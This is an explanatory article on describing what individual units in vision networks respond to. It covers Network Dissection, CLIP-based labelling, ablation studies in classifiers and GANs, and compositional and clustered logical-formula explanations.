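# Describing what individual neurons in vision models respond to

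## What a unit is and what it means to describe one

Neuron description is a set of techniques for studying artificial neural networks that process images. A researcher takes one small part of a trained network, records how strongly it responds to many images, and assigns it a short text, such as "dog" or "striped", that fits the images it responds to most strongly. Papers call this text a description, an explanation or a label. Neuron description is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines the computations inside a network and not only its outputs.

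People describe neurons to learn why a network gives the answers it does, and a wrong description can mislead them. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a network that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. One of its neurons is described as "lung opacity" but responds to markings specific to one hospital. A doctor who reads the description would trust the prediction in the mistaken belief that the neuron had detected lung opacity.

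### Units and their activations

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers to produce an output, such as a score for each of 1,000 object classes. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list. A neuron is one position in such a list. To compute the number at that position, the network multiplies each incoming number by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that image.

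Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position of the image, which produces a grid of numbers called an activation map. A layer holds many such grids, called channels. If a channel responds to dog faces, its map has high values where the face is and low values elsewhere. To get one number per image, researchers pool the map by taking its average or its maximum. A small dog in the corner of a street scene may give a high maximum but a low average. Some methods, such as Network Dissection (2017), skip the pooling and compare the map with the image position by position.

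Vision transformers, the newer design, cut the image into patches. They carry a separate list of numbers for each patch through the layers, plus one extra list from which the network computes its output. Each neuron therefore has an activation at every patch, and here too a researcher has to pool the values or pick one.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as a part of a network that can have a meaning of its own and that gives a single number for each input. This deliberately broad definition covers neurons, pooled channels, weighted sums of many neurons, and features of a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large learned set. It excludes larger components such as attention heads.

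To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher runs a collection of images, called the probing dataset, through the network and records the unit's activation for each. The images with the highest activations are the unit's top-activating images. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate these terms with a small invented example. The probing dataset has six photographs: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit activates strongly only on the dogs and the cat, so those three are its top-activating images. "Pet" is a good description of the unit, while "dog" is too specific because it leaves out the cat, and "animal" is too generic because it includes the bear, the monkey and the flamingo.

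You can't reject "animal" by looking at the top-activating images alone, since all three show animals. The evidence against it is that the unit stays inactive for images of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and we have that evidence only because someone put those images in the probing dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues give a real example of this danger, a 2021 finding that some neurons in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a completely different one on another. They attribute this partly to the choice of data and partly to the habit of inspecting only the top-activating inputs.

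### The task in formal terms

Yan and colleagues state the task in a form that covers most existing methods. A unit is a function f that takes an image x and returns a number. A concept is also a function, c, which takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the concept is present. So "cat" as a concept is not the word but the rule that assigns 1 to pictures with a cat and 0 to pictures without one. Given a concept set C and a function sim that measures how similar f and c are, a description method returns

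ĉ = the concept c in C with the highest sim(f, c).

Nobody can evaluate f and c on every possible image, so the method estimates their overall similarity from their values f(x₁), f(x₂), … and c(x₁), c(x₂), … on the images in the probing dataset.

Yan and colleagues point out that describing a unit is roughly the reverse of machine learning. Training searches for a network that reproduces a fixed human concept, such as the class label "dog", while description searches for a human concept that matches a unit in a fixed network. This parallel lets them use bounds from statistical learning theory. If the concept set is finite and the probing images are drawn independently from one source, the concept that scores highest on those images is, with high probability, nearly as similar to the unit overall as the best concept in the set. The shortfall shrinks with more images and grows slowly with the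 number of concepts.

Suppose similarity means accuracy, the share of images on which the unit (reduced to "active" or "inactive") agrees with the concept. With 10,000 images and 1,000 concepts, their formula puts the shortfall at no more than about 0.05, with 95% confidence. This bound is of little use for rare concepts, because if a unit is active on one image in a thousand, a description that applies to no image already agrees with it 99.9% of the time. The guarantee also concerns only the best concept in the set, which may itself be a poor match.

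Four choices remain open in the formula, and methods differ in how they fill them.

The first step is to choose the images, for the reason the flamingo example illustrates. Researchers commonly use the network's training or validation data, or a special dataset with detailed labels. Oikarinen and colleagues add that a description should be judged on different images from those used to produce it, since it can fit chance features of a particular sample.

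A unit's description also depends on the candidate texts. Many methods choose from a fixed concept set, such as the labels of a dataset or a list of common English words. If "pet" is not on the list, the unit in the example will get "dog" or "animal", however good the rest of the method is. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) shows how much the list matters by describing the same neurons from two different pools of text. For one neuron, a pool of 30,000 common words gave "snowy" and "frost", but also "closings" and "advent". A pool of sentences about object classes gave "Picture with falling snowflakes" and, further down, a sentence about a photograph of a holiday service. Other methods have no list and use a captioning or language model to write a text for each unit.

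The method also needs concept labels, which are the values of c. Human annotators can mark each image 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, or several crowd workers can vote, with the share of yes votes used as the value. This is slow, because labelling 1,000 concepts on 50,000 images takes 50 million judgements. A model can estimate the values instead, but its mistakes then carry over into the description. An image generator can also draw new pictures from the text of the concept, which the method then counts as positive examples.

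The remaining choice is the similarity function. Methods have used intersection over union, correlation, the area under the ROC curve and several others. These are not interchangeable, because on the same unit and the same images, some favour descriptions like "dog" and others do not distinguish "pet" from "animal".

### Models that compare images with texts

Many methods since 2022 get their concept labels from an image–text model, the best known of which is CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns a text into a list of the same length, so that both are points in one shared space. Training takes a large batch of pairs (32,768 in the paper) and adjusts both networks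 so that each image lies close to its own text and far from the texts of the other images. Closeness here is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two lists when they are treated as vectors. To classify a photograph, one writes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for each class and picks the sentence closest to the image. Without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on those examples.

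For neuron description the attraction is obvious: anyone can type in a concept and get a score for every image, with no annotators. But a CLIP score is comparative. The training objective asks which text in the batch belongs to an image, and turns similarities into shares that add up to 1 across the texts on offer. Add another text and all the shares change. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced this objective with a separate yes-or-no question for every image–text pair. Their model, SigLIP, multiplies the similarity s of a pair by a learned number t, adds a learned number b, and converts the result into a probability:

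p = 1 / (1 + e^−(t·s + b)).

Because p no longer depends on the other texts, it is a natural stand-in for c(x), though an imperfect one. Training treats the text of every other image as a mismatch, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues call "usually noisy and imperfect". Also, p estimates whether a text is the caption of an image, whereas c(x) should indicate whether the concept is in the image. Captions can leave out things that are in the image; the caption of a living room photo, for example, rarely mentions the lamp.

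### Units that respond to several things

Searching for the single best concept assumes that there is one. "Pet" covers both the dogs and the cats that activate the unit in the earlier example, but many real units respond to things with no such common name. Researchers call these units polysemantic. Gandelsman and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that correspond to both ships and cars. "Vehicle" is too generic a description for such a neuron if trains and bicycles leave it inactive. The texts for another of their neurons include a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff, which probably have no common name. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a polysemantic unit as an "or" of several concepts. A description that names only one of them is then too specific, just as "dog" is for the pet unit.

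*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, uses a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic if it activates strongly for two distinct concepts and changing its activation also affects the network's behaviour towards both. Researchers who describe neurons usually check only the first of these conditions.

The most common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents many more features than a layer has dimensions. In a layer of 500 neurons, at most 500 directions can all be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly so. A network that uses these extra directions can store more features, though they interfere with one another somewhat. Each neuron then helps represent many unrelated features, and the units worth describing may be directions that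 run across neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons do not prove this hypothesis, citing a 2024 result in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were no more features than neurons. Individual neurons may also matter because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gives the neurons' own axes a special role in the computation that an arbitrary direction lacks.

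### What activates a unit and what the unit does

Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish between input-based and output-based descriptions of a unit. An input-based description, the kind discussed so far, approximates the function from an image to the unit's activation. An output-based description approximates how the network's output depends on z when we set the unit's activation to some number z and leave the other units in its layer unchanged.

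A unit's effect on a model's output can differ from what activates the unit. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from a language model. One feature activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but amplifying it makes the model produce text about war. Both facts are needed to understand that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

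They also compared the two kinds of description over thousands of features in four language models. In the input test, another model used the description to write one group of sentences that should activate the feature and another that should not. The description passed if the feature's mean activation was higher on the first group. In the output test, they generated text while amplifying the feature and, separately, two random ones. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of text fitted the description. Descriptions made from the top-activating texts did better on the input test, and descriptions made from the words that the feature promotes did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Descriptions that combined the sources generally did best on both tests.

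A language model outputs words, which makes it easier to describe how a neuron affects the output. An image classifier outputs only class scores. CLIP is an exception because it represents images in the same space as texts, and Gandelsman and colleagues used this to describe its neurons. The neurons' direct contribution to the output is nearly constant, and removing neurons understates their effect because other parts of the network compensate. The researchers therefore measured what each neuron contributes through later attention layers. When they replaced these contributions with their averages for all neurons in one late layer, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6%. When they instead replaced the activations themselves, which lets the rest of the network compensate, accuracy was 52.3%. Each neuron's contribution was significant for fewer than 2% of images and lay close to a single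 direction in the shared space, which they approximated as a weighted sum of a limited number of texts.

They report that these texts also track which images activate the neuron, so input and output descriptions may agree more closely in CLIP than in the business-and-war case. But CLIP is only one family of models, and most vision networks have no text space to read from. Nearly all descriptions of vision units are input-based. Oikarinen and colleagues, who work on input-based descriptions, consider the output side equally important and think an ideal description would cover both. Someone who reads the input-based label "dog" on a unit learns which photographs activate it, but would need a further experiment to find out whether the network uses the unit to recognise dogs.

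## Network Dissection and labelled image regions, 2014 to 2020

An early way to name the units of a vision network was to ask people. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two convolutional networks of the same design. One was trained to sort 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 object classes, and the other to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bookstores. The scene network was trained without object labels, so if some of its units responded to beds or lamps, learning to recognise scenes must have been enough to produce those units.

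The team first worked out which part of an image each unit responds to. They covered a square of 11 by 11 pixels, ran the altered image through the network and recorded how much the unit's activation changed, then repeated this at about 5,000 positions per image. A large change means the unit's activation depends on the covered patch. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, after pooling, units responded to a region about 72 pixels across, although the network's architecture would allow 195.

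Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked at those regions in 60 top-activating images per unit. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and placed the theme in one of six groups, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. They also had to reject three decoy images before they could submit. In each layer, around 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. Early layers had more units for colours and simple elements, while later layers had more for objects and scenes.

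Of the 256 units in that last layer of the scene network, 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to different types of lamp, while 115 did not detect objects. The ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs. Zhou and colleagues also asked why some objects get many units and others none. The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in a set of annotated scene photographs, but at 0.84 with the number of scene classes for which that object is the best clue. So training seems to favour objects that help distinguish scenes over objects that are just common.

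This procedure requires new human work for every network. Because the workers see only the top-activating images, if they labelled a unit that responds to a single breed of dog as "dog", the label would get a perfect score.

### Network Dissection and the Broden dataset

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaces the workers with images in which people have already marked the concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. It treats each unit as if it were a program for outlining one concept, and looks for the concept the unit outlines best.

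"Network Dissection" introduced Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset", which combines five existing datasets of scenes, objects, object parts, materials and textures. Broden also labels every pixel with one of eleven common colour names, assigned automatically.

| Kind of concept | Number of concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
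| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, while the others apply to individual pixels. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in one of the original datasets is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, excluded 29 very general words such as "machine", and dropped every label with fewer than ten images. They count 1,197 concepts, fewer than the sum of the table's rows, presumably because some words appear in more than one row.

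### From an activation map to a label

The method runs every Broden image through the network and records the activation map of each channel, or unit. It then sets a threshold T for each unit so that the activation exceeds T at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. Each unit needs its own threshold because some units produce much larger activations than others. On a map of 13 by 13 positions, 0.5% is less than one position per image on average, so most images have no active region for a given unit.

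The activation map is much coarser than the label mask, so the method enlarges it to the same size by bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the nearest original values. Every pixel at or above T then counts as active. This gives a binary mask M(x) for each image x, which the method can compare with L(x), the mask of pixels labelled with a concept.

The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two masks, with pixel counts summed over the dataset before the division:

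IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|.

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, 3,000 pixels are labelled "car", and 500 pixels are in both groups. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 500 = 3,500 pixels, so the IoU is 500/3,500, or about 0.14. Half of the unit's active area lies on cars, but that half covers only a sixth of the car area.

Not every original dataset has every kind of label, so the sums include only images with at least one label of the same kind as the concept. Otherwise, a unit for striped textures would score lower for responding to stripes in photographs where nobody had labelled textures.

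Each unit receives the concept with the highest IoU, and Bau and colleagues call the unit a detector if that IoU is above 0.04. This cut-off is less lenient than it looks because the activation threshold keeps scores down. If a unit is active on 0.5% of the area and a concept covers 10% of it, the IoU can't exceed 0.05, even if every active pixel lies on the concept. In 2017 slides from MIT CSAIL, their laboratory, the examples of good detectors are a car unit with an IoU of 0.13 and a road unit with an IoU of 0.15.

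The IoU threshold of 0.04 determines which units get a label. In one dissection report from MIT CSAIL, the best concepts for some units just below the threshold are "tree", "snow", "person" and "grass", all with an IoU of 0.03. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable, so the choice matters less for comparing networks than for deciding whether a particular unit is a tree detector.

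### How many detectors there are, and where

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images per unit with the most active regions highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The network was AlexNet, a 2012 design with five convolutional layers, trained on scenes. They restricted the comparison to units for which raters had accepted a description written by a person. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the work, broke these units down by kind of concept:

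| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with an accepted human description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| – colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| – texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| – material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| – part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| – object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| – scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
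| Human descriptions that new raters accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection labels that raters accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Colours and textures account for 55 of the 57 units in the first layer, while objects dominate the last. The automatic labels are worst in the first layer. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary, since Broden's colours and textures match only a minority of the patterns that people recognise there. Even in the last layer, raters rejected 29% of the automatic labels and only 9% of the human ones. In some disagreements the two labels are close, as with a unit that a person described as "horizontal lines" and the automatic method labelled "crosswalk".

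The number of detectors depends on which kinds of concept are counted. For an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, the laboratory's slides list 81 object detectors among the 256 units of the last convolutional layer, covering 40 different objects. The dissection report with the near-miss "tree" unit includes all kinds of concept and lists 99 detectors among 256 units, covering 61 concepts. More than half of the units in that layer therefore have no label above the cut-off.

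Zhou and colleagues compared networks by counting the different concepts that had at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. ResNet ranked first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, so the deeper designs mostly did better. But a layer with more units can detect more concepts just because of its size, which they list as a possible bias. VGG ranked first when they divided the count by the number of units. Tripling the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 units produced many more detected concepts, but increasing it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

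The training task also affected which detectors a network had. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, probably because a scene contains several objects. Self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks constructed from unlabelled images, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One such network, trained to add colour to grey photographs, received no colour in its input and had almost no colour detectors.

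Zhou and colleagues also continued training an ImageNet network on scenes. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 still responded to the same concept afterwards and 117 responded to a different one. For example, a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls. In most cases where the concept changed, the old and new concepts looked alike in shape, texture or colour, which suggests that training reuses what a unit already responds to.

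### The rotation experiment

This approach assumes that single units are a sensible place to look for concepts. In 2013, other researchers reported that individual units were no more meaningful than random weighted sums of units. If so, the label "car" would not set unit 79 apart, because any random direction in the layer would also match some concept.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet. They drew a random rotation Q of the 256-dimensional space and replaced the layer's output f(x) with Qf(x), so each new unit was a weighted sum of all the old ones. With only two units, one that responds to dogs and one that responds to cars, a 45-degree rotation would give a new unit equal to their sum divided by √2, which would respond to both dogs and cars.

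A rotation loses no information, since the rest of the network can rotate the output back before using it, so the rotated network can give exactly the same answers as the original. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, when it should have stayed about the same if meaningful directions were everywhere. The researchers also tried partial rotations, and the number fell further the more they rotated.

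In the extended version, Zhou and colleagues checked that a network can learn from the rotated layer. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3%, then reset and retrained the top layers. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated units. They also repeated the full rotation ten times each on a scene network and an ImageNet network, and the number of detected concepts dropped in both.

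These results are good evidence that training aligns some concepts with single units, and that this alignment is separate from how well the network performs. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, provides further evidence. It raised a scene network's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but left it with many fewer detectors. The rotation result is weaker evidence on whether single units are the best directions to describe, because it compares them only with random directions. Researchers still dispute whether a carefully chosen direction could match a concept better than any single unit does.

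One of the rotated units also shows that top-activating images can mislead. Its strongest image patches made it look like a consistent head detector, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best original unit.

### Switching units off in image generators

IoU is an input-based score. Researchers can test whether the rest of the network uses a unit by setting that unit's activation to zero and seeing what changes.

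Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, did this in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to turn a list of random numbers into a realistic image. A unit in such a generator is active before the image exists, so it can't be detecting anything in the image, but its map can still be compared with the finished picture. Generated images have no pixel labels, so the researchers used a segmentation model, a second network trained to outline objects in photographs. One unit in a generator of dining rooms matched tables of different colours and materials, seen from different viewpoints, with an IoU of 0.34.

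They then measured a set of units' effect on a concept c as

effect = (average area of c with the units forced on) − (average area of c with the units forced off),

divided by the usual area of c, so that rare and common objects are comparable. Objects mostly depended on several units at once. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the researchers gave each unit a dial between 0 and 1, adjusted all the dials together to make the effect large, and added a penalty that kept the set small.

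Researchers switched off sets of 20 units, out of 512, in a network that generates images of conference rooms. Depending on the set, this removed most of the people, curtains or windows. When they targeted tables and chairs, these became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. The researchers suggest that the network has learned to treat chairs as a defining part of a conference room.

They also repaired a generator by switching off faulty units. A person could look at the ten images that most activated each of 512 units and find, in about ten minutes, 20 units that produced visible flaws. Switching these off improved the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better). Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. The test images were ones that activated the faulty units strongly, so the gain on an average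 image would be smaller. Still, the difference from random units is hard to explain unless the 20 chosen units contributed to the flaws.

### Removing units from a classifier

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, combined the labels with the removal tests. Their classifier was a VGG-16 network trained on 365 kinds of scene. A segmentation model again replaced Broden's hand labels, so they could use any photographs and score each unit against 1,825 concepts. They also loosened the activation threshold from the top 0.5% of positions to the top 1%.

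The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours, so units that match whole objects appear mainly at the end of the network.

The segmentation model makes many mistakes. Its average IoU against human outlines was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials, so a unit's score compares one rough outline with another. The researchers could check one label, "airplane", independently because ImageNet has two classes of aeroplane. The unit with that label had an IoU of 9.0% with the segmentation model's outlines. A simple cut-off on the unit's highest activation in an image separated ImageNet's aeroplanes from everything else with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, the average of the success rates on aeroplanes and on other images.

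This is impressive for one unit in a network trained without aeroplane labels, but the unit isn't a reliable aeroplane detector. If it correctly classified 85.6% of aeroplane images and 85.6% of other images, then in a set with one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes it would catch about two aeroplanes and wrongly flag about 144 other images.

In the removal tests, the researchers set units to zero without retraining the network, then measured how accurately it could still distinguish one kind of scene from all the others. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The four units whose individual removal most reduced accuracy for "ski resort" had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree.

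| Units removed (of 512) | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing those 20 units only slightly lowered the network's accuracy over all 365 classes, from 53.3% to 52.6%. Results for the other classes were similar to those for ski resorts. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on separate ones, so the ranking can't simply have fitted chance features of the test images.

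These figures help explain an earlier finding. As *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) recounts, other researchers had found that removing units selective for one class reduced overall accuracy no more than removing other units, which raised doubts about whether selective units matter. But overall accuracy is an average over hundreds of classes, so it hardly changes even if a network loses nearly all its ability to recognise one class, such as ski resorts.

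The removal test shows that the network needs the "snow" unit to recognise ski resorts. It doesn't show that the unit contributes information about snow, since a unit with a modest IoU for snow is also active on other things. The labels do make sense for the class, and snow, mountains, houses and trees are unlikely to top the list by accident. Bau and colleagues also altered a ski resort photograph imperceptibly so that the network called it a bedroom. The four ski resort units became less active, and units for beds, heads and sofas became active where there were no such things. This supports the labels, but a direct test would have to change only the snow in the image.

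The evidence from generators is stronger on this point because the effect is visible in the image. In a generator of church exteriors, the researchers switched off the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees. The area of trees fell by 53.3% over 10,000 images, while the buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had stood in front of them. The label predicted what would disappear, but nearly half of the tree area remained and must have come from other units.

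Forcing on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings, most easily where there was already a window, and the doors suited each building in size and style. The same units produced almost no doors in trees or the sky. A unit's effect therefore depends on the surrounding image, which a one-word label doesn't describe.

### Limits of the method

Network Dissection can only assign concepts that are labelled in Broden. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of an unlabelled concept that a unit might respond to. A unit that responds to one kind of wooden chair leg might match "chair" too poorly to pass the cut-off, and would then be counted as having no meaning. The method also assigns only one concept to a polysemantic unit, such as a GoogLeNet unit that was active on both horses and dogs. Compositional Explanations (2020) removed this restriction by allowing combinations such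 as "horse or dog".

Adding concepts to the list takes a lot of work, because somebody has to outline each one in many images. Broden combined five existing datasets and still had an average of only 38 images per scene concept. A segmentation model can label more photographs with little effort, but it has to be trained on outlined examples and can label only the concepts in them. For chest X-rays, a researcher would have to start again with new labels.

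The threshold also discards most of the information in a unit's activations, because it treats everything below the top 0.5% as inactive and everything above it as the same. Zhou and colleagues varied the threshold and found that looser settings gave more units general labels such as colours and textures. One of their units responds to paintings and another to horses, but with a loose threshold the best label for both is "brown". They chose the strict threshold because it brings out the specific concepts. As a result, the label "horse" describes only the unit's strongest responses and leaves out the brown things that activate it more weakly.

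Labels based only on a unit's top-activating images can be misleading. In *GAN Dissection*, people who saw the 20 top-activating images of one living-room unit called it "sofa". The automatic method used 1,000 images and labelled the same unit "ceiling", because the unit was often active on ceilings in images beyond the first 20.

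## Logical formulas and weighted sums of concepts, 2020 to 2024

Between 2020 and 2024, four methods used longer descriptions for units that respond to several things, some more strongly than others.

A hypothetical unit helps to compare logical formulas with weighted sums. Suppose the probing dataset has 1,000 images, 100 with a dog, 100 with a cat and 800 with neither. Each animal fills a fifth of its image, so dogs cover 2% of all pixels and cats another 2%. The unit's activation is about 10 on dogs, about 4 on cats and close to zero everywhere else. A complete description would include both animals and the unit's stronger response to dogs.

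### Formulas with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept Network Dissection's masks, threshold and IoU score but allowed the label to be a logical formula. "Dog OR cat" covers every pixel that has either label. AND keeps only the pixels that have both, and NOT selects the pixels outside a mask. They labeled one unit in their network "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The length of a formula is the number of concepts in it, so this one has length three.

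There are too many possible formulas to test them all. Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts, and joining three of them with OR alone gives about 224 million combinations. They therefore used beam search, which builds formulas one concept at a time. It scores each concept on its own, as Network Dissection does, and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then combines each of these with every concept on the list, scores the results and keeps the ten best. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

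Beam search can miss the best formula because it drops concepts that score poorly alone but would do well in combination. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that beam search therefore cannot show whether better formulas exist, and proposes a search guaranteed to find the best one.

Mu and Andreas described the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. Network Dissection labelled one of the units "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A three-concept formula raised this to 0.12 and a ten-concept formula to 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excludes football fields. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was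 the closest single concept on the list.

Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 random units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. In 50 of the 88 meaningful cases, the words in the formula were clearly related, for example as kinds of tower. Another ten were narrower versions of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue. In the remaining 28, the concepts looked alike but had no obvious shared meaning. For example, they interpret "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as a detector of vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label. That is plausible, but people can usually find something that three objects have in common if they look for it, so 69% may be too high.

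Formulas help describe a unit that responds strongly to several things, but they still miss weaker responses. The invented unit is an example. Only the top 0.5% of positions count as active, and all of these lie on dogs. The search returns "dog" because its IoU is 0.5/2 = 0.25, while "dog OR cat" gets 0.5/4 = 0.125. The cats enlarge the union without adding to the intersection.

### Accuracy and "copy-paste" images

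For each unit, Mu and Andreas measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activated that unit. Accuracy tended to be higher for units with a higher IoU (a correlation of 0.31), and the correlation was stronger with longer formulas. Clear, typical photographs may be easier both for the network to classify and for a formula to match, so the correlation doesn't show that describable units make the network more accurate.

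They found the opposite, a correlation of −0.60, in a language network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, because the units with the best descriptions often detected superficial clues, such as the word "nobody". Whether a describable unit is a good sign depends on whether its concept is relevant to the task.

The formulas can also be used to predict how the network will classify new images. The layer Mu and Andreas studied feeds directly into the class scores, so the weight between a unit and a class shows how much the unit supports that class. One of the units that most supported "swimming hole" had a formula for water that isn't blue. If that formula is right, making the water blue should lower the score for that class. When Mu and Andreas recoloured the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, the network's answer changed to "grotto". Several other networks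 trained on the same scenes made the same mistake.

Another unit contributed to the classification "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. When the researchers pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network classified it as a clean room, although the other networks did not. The effect depended on the pasted object's size and position, and the original classification returned if the object was too small. The igloo worked quite reliably, but a similar attempt to change a classification from street to fire escape was less reliable.

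These "copy-paste" images are better evidence for the formulas than the IoU scores, because they test a prediction on images outside the probing dataset. But the researchers picked the units and made the images by hand, and recolouring water changes the activations of many units. To show that the predicted unit caused the change in classification, they would have to hold its activation at the original value and check whether the classification still changed.

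### Dividing the activations into bands

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extended the formulas to weaker activations. The method uses K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort all of a unit's non-zero activations into five groups of similar values. Each group defines a range. For each range, the method counts a pixel as active only if its activation falls within that range, then searches for the three-concept formula with the highest IoU.

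Each unit now needs five searches, and one search with the original method took about an hour. La Rosa and colleagues sped it up by first estimating each formula's IoU, based mainly on the sizes and positions of the labelled regions. The estimate is never lower than the true value, so the search can safely skip a formula whose estimate is too low to rank among the best. On average, this cut the number of formulas that needed an exact IoU from about 39,700 to about 130 per unit, and the time to under two minutes.

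For the invented unit, a band of strong activations would get the label "dog" and a band of weaker ones "cat". These labels show both that the unit responds to the two animals and that it responds more strongly to dogs, which a single formula couldn't do.

In real networks, the weakest bands mostly matched no specific concept. In the last layer of a scene-trained ResNet-18, the formulas for these bands were often lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few formulas came up for many units. La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks and got similar formulas in every band. They concluded that these are default labels, which the search returns when the activations are effectively random. In a sample of 128 units, 93% of the weakest bands and 37% of the next weakest had a default label, compared with 1% or fewer of the stronger bands.

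Whether a band gets a default label seems to depend on how close its activations are to zero. In a DenseNet layer without ReLU, activations can be negative, so the values near zero fall in the middle band. In that layer, 95% of the middle bands had default labels, but only 5% of the lowest and highest bands did.

The default labels also show why a high IoU can be meaningless. The weakest activation band in the ResNet-18 had the highest mean IoU, 0.27, while the strongest had 0.09. Weak activations cover large parts of the images, as do the colours black, blue and grey, so they overlap a lot even if the unit does not respond to colour.

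Above the default bands, labels often became more specific as activation increased. Moderate activations matched general concepts such as buildings or sky, and often surrounded the object that produced the strongest activations. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings, but another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands.

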